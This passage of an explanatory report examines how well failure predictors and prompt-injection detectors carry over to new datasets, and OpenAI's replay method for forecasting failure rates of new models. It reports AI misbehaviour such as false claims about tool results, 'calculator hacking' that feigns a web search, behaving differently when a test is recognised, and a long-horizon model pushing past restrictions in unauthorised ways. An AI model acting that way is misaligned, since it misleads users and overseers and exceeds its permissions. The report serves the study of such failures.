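| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
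| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that AUROC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower on datasets held out of training than in cross-validation, although the published values for the smallest model differ by 0.169. For Llama, the probe put 4 in 1,000 pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt in the wrong order in cross-validation, and 88 in 1,000 when it had not been trained on data from the same source.

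Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and on these the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997. But test prompts from the same source as the training data don't test how well the probe works on a new dataset. The next table compares accuracy on these official test sets with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences mean little.

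| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (company emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The probe wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of Enron emails when the Enron dataset was in its training data, and about 17% when that dataset was held out. This is likely because most of the other emails in the collection carried prompt injections, so the probe had learned to associate emails with attacks.

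Datasets that are entirely malicious or entirely harmless make this kind of shortcut easy, but they don't account for the whole gap. On five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the tested dataset was left out of training. The true gap may be larger than measured, because some harmless datasets share identical prompts, so a held-out dataset wasn't always entirely new.

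### How little one average says about the next dataset

The published 95% interval for Llama's AUROC on held-out datasets is 0.911 to 0.915, but it reflects only the number of prompts. Anyone using the probe on a new source also needs to know how much results vary between sources, and they vary a lot. The probe caught 91% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench, although both consist largely of direct requests for harmful content. Across the 17 datasets, accuracy averages 80.6% with a standard deviation of 16 points. If the datasets were a random sample of possible sources, the average would be uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, and accuracy on any single new source would be far more uncertain.

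The results also depend on the model. InjecAgent is a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. When it was held out, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of these attacks and the one on the smallest Qwen caught none. Larger models didn't always do better. A probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B caught only 29%.

Part of the trouble is that no single cut-off suits all the datasets. The best cut-off was 0.01 for two held-out datasets and 0.73 for another. Such differences can also lower the AUROC, because Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets before calculating it. Suppose harmless prompts score 0.01 and attacks 0.10 in one dataset, while in another of the same size and mix they score 0.50 and 0.90. The ranking within each dataset is perfect, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the attacks in the first dataset score lower than the harmless prompts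 in the second. Ranking was also weak within some datasets. The AUROC for single mixed datasets ranged from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables.

### Looking for the shortcuts

To check whether the activations reveal a prompt's source, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right for 89.1% of prompts when it used ordinary activations. It was right for 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. (A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept.)

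The next step was to find out which features owed their weight to particular datasets. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. Fomin defines the feature's retention as

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

and calls the feature a shortcut if the retention is below 0.5, meaning that leaving out some single dataset removes more than half of its weight. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). These shares depend on the chosen limit. For Llama, a limit of 0.3 gives 14% and a limit of 0.7 gives 56%.

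Some shortcuts are hard to spot without holding out whole datasets. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they looked like useful signs of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

Removing all 14 of these features changed the average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because the predictor could use other features that carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts explain the gap.

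### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, the first six on Llama and the last on Gemma. On Llama, the probe's accuracy on held-out datasets was 81.8% without any remedy.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier so that a second one can't guess the source | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best reveal the source | −1.75 |
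| Give every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets extra weight, but less than that | −0.5 |
| Give every category of attack the same weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Remove the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The most informative test removed the 16 directions that reveal a prompt's source. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the ones that reveal the source must also help to identify attacks. For example, the output of a software tool in a prompt reveals the prompt's source but may also be a reason to look for a hidden instruction. Removing the source directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent.

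Fomin tuned these seven methods reasonably but not exhaustively, so better versions might recover more accuracy. Still, none came close to restoring the accuracy estimated by cross-validation.

### What carries over to predicting failures

Fomin's labels record whether a prompt is malicious, not whether a model answered it badly, and the two can be almost unrelated. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B failed on 93 of 1,565 answers to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. A perfect detector of harmful requests would give all of these requests the same score, so its AUROC for predicting which answers failed would be 0.5.

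The flaw in the random split does carry over, because it arises whenever sources have different failure rates. Take two datasets of equal size with failure rates $a$ and $b$, where $b$ is the higher. A predictor that knows only which dataset a prompt comes from has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{b}{a+b} + \frac{1-a}{2-a-b}\right).$$

| Failure rates in the two datasets | AUROC from the source alone |
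|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 1.00 |
| 5% and 50% | 0.78 |
| 20% and 40% | 0.62 |
| 30% and 30% | 0.50 |

Fomin's collection, in which each dataset is either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, is close to the top row. A failure dataset that takes its failures from bug reports and its successes from everyday chats belongs in the top row, and its cross-validation results would be just as useless. Benchmarks that a model partly passes and partly fails belong further down, because recognizing the source helps less with predicting failure.

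The size of Fomin's gap therefore doesn't carry over to failure prediction, which has its own measurements. When Zhou and colleagues withheld entire benchmarks from a predictor based on demand ratings, its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.75. That drop happens to be about as large as the gap for Llama, but predictors that used other features lost much more. *PredictaBoard*'s predictors also got worse on a second benchmark.

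The comparison also needs care because a prompt's source is legitimately useful for predicting failure, since some benchmarks are harder than others. A detector of malicious prompts shouldn't need the source, because whether a prompt is malicious doesn't depend on whether it came from Enron or a hacking contest. Removing all information about the source would therefore probably hurt failure prediction even more than it hurt Fomin's probes.

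A researcher can report AUROC within each dataset as well as across all of them to measure how much of a predictor's score comes from recognizing a prompt's source. An operator can run a similar test on company records by withholding all the prompts from one customer or product at a time.

### Training on questions from a second source

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested whether records from one unfamiliar source help a predictor decide when a model should decline questions from another. Their target model was BERT, an older language model. They trained it to find the answer to a question in a given passage, using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. It answered 81% of new SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in five other datasets.

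The predictor was a random forest with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the model's answer, and the five highest probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. One version was trained only on SQuAD questions, and another on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and a second dataset. The test for both was half SQuAD questions and half questions from a third dataset, which was not used in training. The table gives averages over all 20 choices of second and third dataset.

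| How the system decides which questions to answer | Share answered at 80% accuracy | Share answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Adding the second dataset gained 2.4 percentage points at the lower target, less than half of what the SQuAD predictor gained over the model's own confidence. All the methods were still far from the ideal, particularly at 90% accuracy.

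The model's own confidence did worst because the same confidence level corresponded to different accuracy on different sources. At a stated confidence of 60%, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. A system that relies on this number declines too many familiar questions and too few unfamiliar ones. When all the test questions were from SQuAD, or all were from the new dataset, the trained predictor had almost no advantage. It helped mainly by putting familiar and unfamiliar questions on the same scale. The pooled AUROC example illustrates the problem of scores that are on different scales.

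Records from one dataset improved predictions most on datasets with similar sources. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets from web pages, and records from each improved predictions on the other. No dataset's records improved predictions much on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia also had difficulty with multi-step problems.

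Kamath and colleagues' predictor runs after the model has answered, and it depends heavily on information from the answer. Without the five probabilities, the system could answer only about 25% of questions at 80% accuracy and practically none at 90%. That test left only the two lengths as inputs, so it is weak evidence about predictors that use an embedding or activations. Still, the result means that the gain from a second dataset might be larger or smaller for predictors that see only the prompt.

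### More sources, or no answer to unfamiliar prompts

Fomin's probes lost accuracy on most new sources, even though they had at least 16 datasets to learn from whenever one was held out. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the training data include something similar. The probe detected about 71% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench when only one of the two was held out at a time, but 45% when both were held out.

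But related data can also lower accuracy. Accuracy on a held-out set of email injections rose by 10 points when Fomin also left two other sets of injections out of training. Adding sources is a sensible default, but the only way to find out whether a particular source helps is to test with and without it.

An operator could instead decline every prompt that looks unlike the training data. In the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, a system that recognized SQuAD questions perfectly and answered only those would have answered 50% of all questions with 81% accuracy. That is slightly better than relying on the model's own confidence (48.2%) and worse than using the predictor trained on two datasets (56.1%). Such a system would also decline unfamiliar questions that the model would have answered correctly, which made up more than 40% of the questions in four of the five unfamiliar datasets. Real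 detectors of unfamiliar questions are imperfect, and the one that Kamath and colleagues tried did not perform well.

Declining unfamiliar prompts makes more sense when wrong answers have serious consequences and a person can take over. It doesn't require estimating how often the model fails on kinds of prompts that have no records. Prompts from new sources may be easy to detect, since Fomin's classifier reliably identified which dataset a prompt came from, but it was trained on examples from all of those datasets.

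### Estimating accuracy on a new dataset without labels

Sometimes an operator needs only the model's average accuracy on a new batch of prompts. If the relation between the model's confidence and its accuracy held across datasets, the operator could estimate that average without grading any new answers. *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods for estimating accuracy in this way, using Llama 3 8B and ten datasets, seven with fixed answer choices and three in which the model has to find the answer in a passage.

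On familiar data, the best methods that used a single measurement predicted accuracy with an average error of 3.40 percentage points. Most of them fitted a straight line relating the model's uncertainty to its accuracy. Assuming that accuracy would be the same as on the training data gave an average error of 3.50 points, and the best combination of measurements reduced the error only to 3.36. Using the model's average confidence as the prediction gave an error of 28.7 points. Its largest errors were on the three datasets with passages, where the confidence was far too low.

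Testing on familiar data therefore hardly distinguishes a useful method from one that ignores the new prompts. Hu and colleagues fitted the methods on one dataset and applied them to another. For each of 48 pairs of datasets, they report one method, apparently the most accurate. The table compares some of these methods' errors with the difference between the model's actual scores on the two datasets, which is roughly the error from assuming that the score stays the same.

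| Fitted on | Applied to | Difference in actual scores | Error of the listed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | MMLU (exam questions) | 24.4 points | 3.7 points |
| CosmosQA | HaluEval dialogues | 20.4 | 9.6 |
| CosmosQA | HaluEval summaries | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| TriviaQA with web pages | TriviaQA with Wikipedia | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD | TriviaQA with Wikipedia | 28.8 | 26.2 |

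The unlabelled answers revealed most of the fall in accuracy from CosmosQA to MMLU but essentially none of the fall from CosmosQA to the summaries, even though the summary task, like CosmosQA, has a fixed choice of answers. The listed error, which is for the best method on each pair, was above 10 points for nine of the 48 pairs. An operator would do worse, because choosing the best method requires the labels that the operator is trying to do without.

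The threshold method of Garg and colleagues was the most accurate for eight pairs, including CosmosQA to MMLU. They also proved that no such method can work for every shift, which fits the mixed results. Grading a random sample of 100 answers from any of these datasets would estimate accuracy to within about 10 points 95% of the time, without any assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

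### A parallel from software engineering

Software engineers met the same problem earlier, when they tried to predict which parts of a program contain bugs from measures such as how often programmers had changed the code. In *Cross-project defect prediction*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) trained predictors on one project and tested them on another, in 622 combinations drawn from 12 systems. They counted a prediction as successful if its accuracy, its precision (the share of flagged parts that had bugs) and its recall (the share of buggy parts it flagged) were all above 75%. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) succeeded. A predictor trained on the Firefox browser found 88% of the buggy parts of Internet Explorer, while one trained on Internet Explorer found 4% of those in Firefox. The criterion was strict, since only two of the six published single-project predictors they list had both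 precision and recall above 75%. In *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) replicated 24 later methods on 85 software products and found that they seldom reached 75% on all three measures. In *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction*, Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna (2017) reviewed 30 studies and found conflicting results on whether predictors from other projects do worse than local ones. *Feature-Oriented Defect Prediction* (2021) reports a better result. Its predictors reached median scores of 75% to 81% when trained on a single other project, and training on more projects improved them.

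## What data from deployed systems show

When a company releases a new version of a chatbot, the target model changes at once, while users' prompts change more gradually. OpenAI has used its own chat logs to test how well it can forecast failure rates across such releases. In its method, Deployment Simulation, the company replays past conversations with the new model and counts the failures, without training a predictor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes the results, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

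### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model and keeps each conversation up to that message. The new model then writes its own reply in place of the old one. A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking in OpenAI's case, labels each new reply for every kind of failure the developer wants to track. With $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for the shortened conversations, the forecast for failures of kind $c$ is

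$$\hat r_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_c(h_i, A_i), \quad A_i \sim M_{\text{new}}(h_i),$$

which is the share of new replies that the judge flags. After the release, the same judge labels a sample of real replies, and the developer compares the two rates.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all using the "Thinking" (reasoning) versions. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data.

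The judge looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They were all rare, with rates for GPT-5.4 between 2 and 322 per 100,000 replies.

Models seldom classify real conversations as tests, which is another advantage of real conversations over benchmarks. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a predictor trained on benchmark records will underestimate the risk of real prompts.

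### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the release. After the release, the team made the replay more realistic and registered its main forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Across the three releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

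| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| False claims about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
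| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecasts for disallowed content were mostly too low (eight of eleven), which is the more dangerous direction.

A developer can also forecast failure rates without replay, by assuming that each rate stays the same as with the previous model. Williams and colleagues predicted that replay would beat this no-change forecast. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its log loss, the measure they had registered in advance, was no better on average ($p = 0.66$). The median error, calculated from the published rates, was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. The largest error was a factor of 21 for replay and about 5 for the no-change forecast.

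Replay did better than the no-change forecast on the rates that changed most. It was closer for eight of the 11 kinds of failure whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This comparison favours replay, because it selects the cases where the no-change forecast was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before a release which cases those will be. Still, replay can warn of a change in advance, which a no-change forecast cannot do, and it correctly predicted that false claims about tool results would roughly triple.

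OpenAI also compared replay with a set of difficult test prompts that it uses for launch decisions. The rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 comparisons. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model had failed any of these prompts. When smaller changes were included, replay was correct in 20 of 27 comparisons and the difficult prompts in 16.

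Replay's estimates of the rates themselves were also better than those based on the difficult prompts ($p = 0.047$), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmed because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

### How rare a failure replay can measure

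OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Estimates are rough even for failures that are much more common. A failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear ten times on average in 200,000 replies, but the count could easily be 5 or 16 by chance.

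A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the uneven sampling. Tail extrapolation is another option. Neither helps if old conversations don't contain the kind of prompt that triggers the failure.

### Errors from changed prompts and from imperfect replay

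A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions under which the model serves users. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran another replay after the release, this time with GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Let $a$ be the forecast rate, from GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, $b$ the rate from GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, and $c$ the actual rate. Then

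$$\frac{c}{a} = \frac{b}{a} \times \frac{c}{b}.$$

The replays that give $a$ and $b$ use the same model and software, so $b/a$ measures the effect of changed prompts. Since $b$ and $c$ come from the same model and the same population of prompts, $c/b$ measures the effect of imperfect replay. Suppose the forecast $a$ is 10 per 100,000, the second replay gives $b = 8$ and the actual rate $c$ is 20. The changed prompts multiplied the rate by 0.8, and the actual rate was 2.5 times what the second replay showed, so the forecast was too low by a factor of $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$.

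Imperfect replay was the larger source of error, especially for the worst forecasts. With a perfect replay, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging for forecasting from old prompts, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product, used in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts would be as accurate for a new model with very different capabilities.

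They suspect the main problem was that their replay used different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still called the method "experimental" and warned of significant biases. The warning was based on replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known failure rate, a check that any developer can run before a release.

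The same check might also improve a forecast, but a replay error measured on one model doesn't carry over reliably to the next. For hateful content, GPT-5.2 apparently produced 14.3 failures per 100,000 replies when replayed on its own conversations, compared with 17.8 in actual use. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion would take it from 25 to 31, closer to the actual rate of 39. Correcting the sexual content forecast the same way would lower it from 92 to 81, further from the actual rate of 110.

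Using more recent prompts would probably reduce the error caused by changes in prompts over time. The sample of GPT-5.2 conversations covered more than seven weeks, and failure rates varied from week to week even though the model stayed the same. For the typical kind of failure, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues conclude that the latest prompts may be the best guide. The evidence is indirect, because OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, which could have affected the rates too.

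### Replaying conversations that use tools

Replay is hardest when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on the state of files and services at the time, and it would be unsafe to let an unreleased model change live systems during a test. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

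To test the simulator, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own internal coding sessions in this way, its failure rates were close to the actual ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged about 53% fewer cases of more serious misbehaviour for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its employees' coding tasks differ from outside customers' use.

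The financial company Nubank screens its customer-service agents in a similar way. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), simulated conversations exposed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to interpret them. But Nubank uses artificial responses in place of any tool that could change something, so the tests don't cover delays, side effects or the behaviour of the systems behind the tools.

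### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published for research. With these prompts, which were two or three years old, the average error factor was 2.44, about 40% larger than the 1.75 for recent private conversations. Both averages are apparently geometric means, which a single huge error affects less. An ordinary average of the GPT-5.4 errors alone would be about 2.6. When two models were compared, the WildChat replays correctly showed which would fail more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

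Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that errors from the old prompts were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as false claims about tool results. Two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two messages from the user, which gives such failures few chances to occur. The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with an average error of 2.44. It comes from raw rates, which can give very large ratios when a kind of failure has almost no recorded cases, whereas Williams and colleagues smoothed their counts first.

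Researchers outside OpenAI usually can't see a model's private reasoning, and several kinds of deception are hard to recognize without it. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, the average error for the deceptive and related behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the judge saw only the replies and tool calls, but this difference could be due to chance.

Anyone can run such a replay, but only the developer has the logs needed to check it against actual use. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four laboratories. Because they had no logs from the other three laboratories, they could only compare the resulting ranking of the models with one from another company's automated tests. The rankings agreed closely for the 11 models in both, but this doesn't show that either method gives the right failure rates.

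### Mistakes that a shared judge hides

The same judge labels the replayed replies and the real ones, so the two rates can match closely and both be wrong. Suppose the true rate of some failure triples from 10 to 30 per 100,000 replies when a new model comes out, and the judge also wrongly flags 20 good replies per 100,000 with both models. The measured rate then rises from 30 to 50, an increase of only 67%, even though a false-flag rate of 0.02% would be very low for a model judge.

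OpenAI says that it validated its judges in earlier work, but the GPT-5.5 card describes a possible measurement error. The rate of fabricated facts appeared to rise, and OpenAI suspects that the judge flags some accurate replies because software has removed personal details from the conversations. The judge also relies on the model's reasoning to detect some deception, so if later models reveal less in their reasoning, the measured rate could fall while the deception continues.

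OpenAI is also reporting on its own method and models, from logs that nobody else can inspect. In its favour, the company published the failed prediction about the no-change forecast and the factor-of-21 error. It also corrected two analysis mistakes that had made replay look better than it was.

### Failures that old records don't contain

"Calculator hacking" first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This became the most common kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI recorded for GPT-5.1, but a predictor trained on GPT-5's failures would have had no examples of it. This was a case of concept shift, since ordinary prompts triggered the behaviour and it occurred at a similar rate on WildChat conversations, which people had written before GPT-5.1 existed.

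Replaying GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking. OpenAI says that an automated audit, which searches the replayed replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour, would have found the problem before the release. But the company ran this test after the release, when it already knew about the problem. Finding a single, fairly common failure is also weak evidence that the audit would catch others. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues infer from this that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, which assumes that the audit detects every kind that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 replies.

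The study's worst forecast was for the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. The replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35. Replaying a new model can therefore reveal a new failure and still give a badly wrong rate for it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a larger change in behaviour, seen during limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes in ways its users had not authorized. The existing tests had not captured this. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

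Such prompts would have looked safe in records of the earlier models, because those models gave up. Replaying a single reply might not have revealed the problem either, because the behaviour developed over many steps. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found little benefit from replaying several turns, but those experiments were about forecasts for ordinary chat. GPT-5.6 brought a smaller change of the same sort. OpenAI reports that it goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

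### Replay compared with a trained predictor

A predictor trained on the old model's records could attempt the same forecasts at far lower cost.

| | Replay with the new model | Predictor trained on the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour it reflects | The new model's | The old model's |
| Work for each prompt | One full reply and at least one judgement | A small calculation |
| What it gives | A failure rate for a population of prompts | A risk score for each prompt |
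| New kinds of failure | Can appear in the replies | Missing from the training records |

OpenAI didn't test such a predictor, but its no-change forecast suggests how well one would have predicted average failure rates. A predictor calibrated on the old model has an average score over that model's prompts equal to the model's failure rate. Its forecast for the next model on similar prompts would therefore be close to the no-change forecast. For GPT-5.4, the no-change forecast had a median error of about 1.5, the same as replay, and errors of up to about 5.

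That result concerns only average rates. Suppose the old model fails on 1% of prompts, all of them about law, and the new model fails on 1%, all of them about medicine. A forecast that the failure rate won't change would be exactly right, but a predictor based on the old model's failures would flag the wrong prompts. OpenAI's published rates can't show how often shifts like this happen, because they don't identify which conversations each model failed on.

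The two methods can also be combined. The replies from a replay, with the judge's labels, give the developer a dataset of the new model's failures before release. For common failures, this dataset may be large enough to train a new predictor. At GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts, 200,000 replays would contain more than 600 cases. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, they would contain about 20, which is very few to learn from.

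A predictor can help choose which conversations to replay. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 that will make the new model fail, and the developer can replay only 100,000. A random choice finds about 10 failures. If 40 of the 100 failures are among the 100,000 conversations that an old predictor ranks as riskiest, the developer could spend half the replays on those and half on the rest, and find about 23. The estimate of the overall failure rate would be no more precise, because only one in 18 of the lower-ranked conversations is replayed, so each failure found there has to count 18 times. Replaying some of the lower-ranked conversations is still worthwhile, because failures that the old model never had could turn up anywhere.
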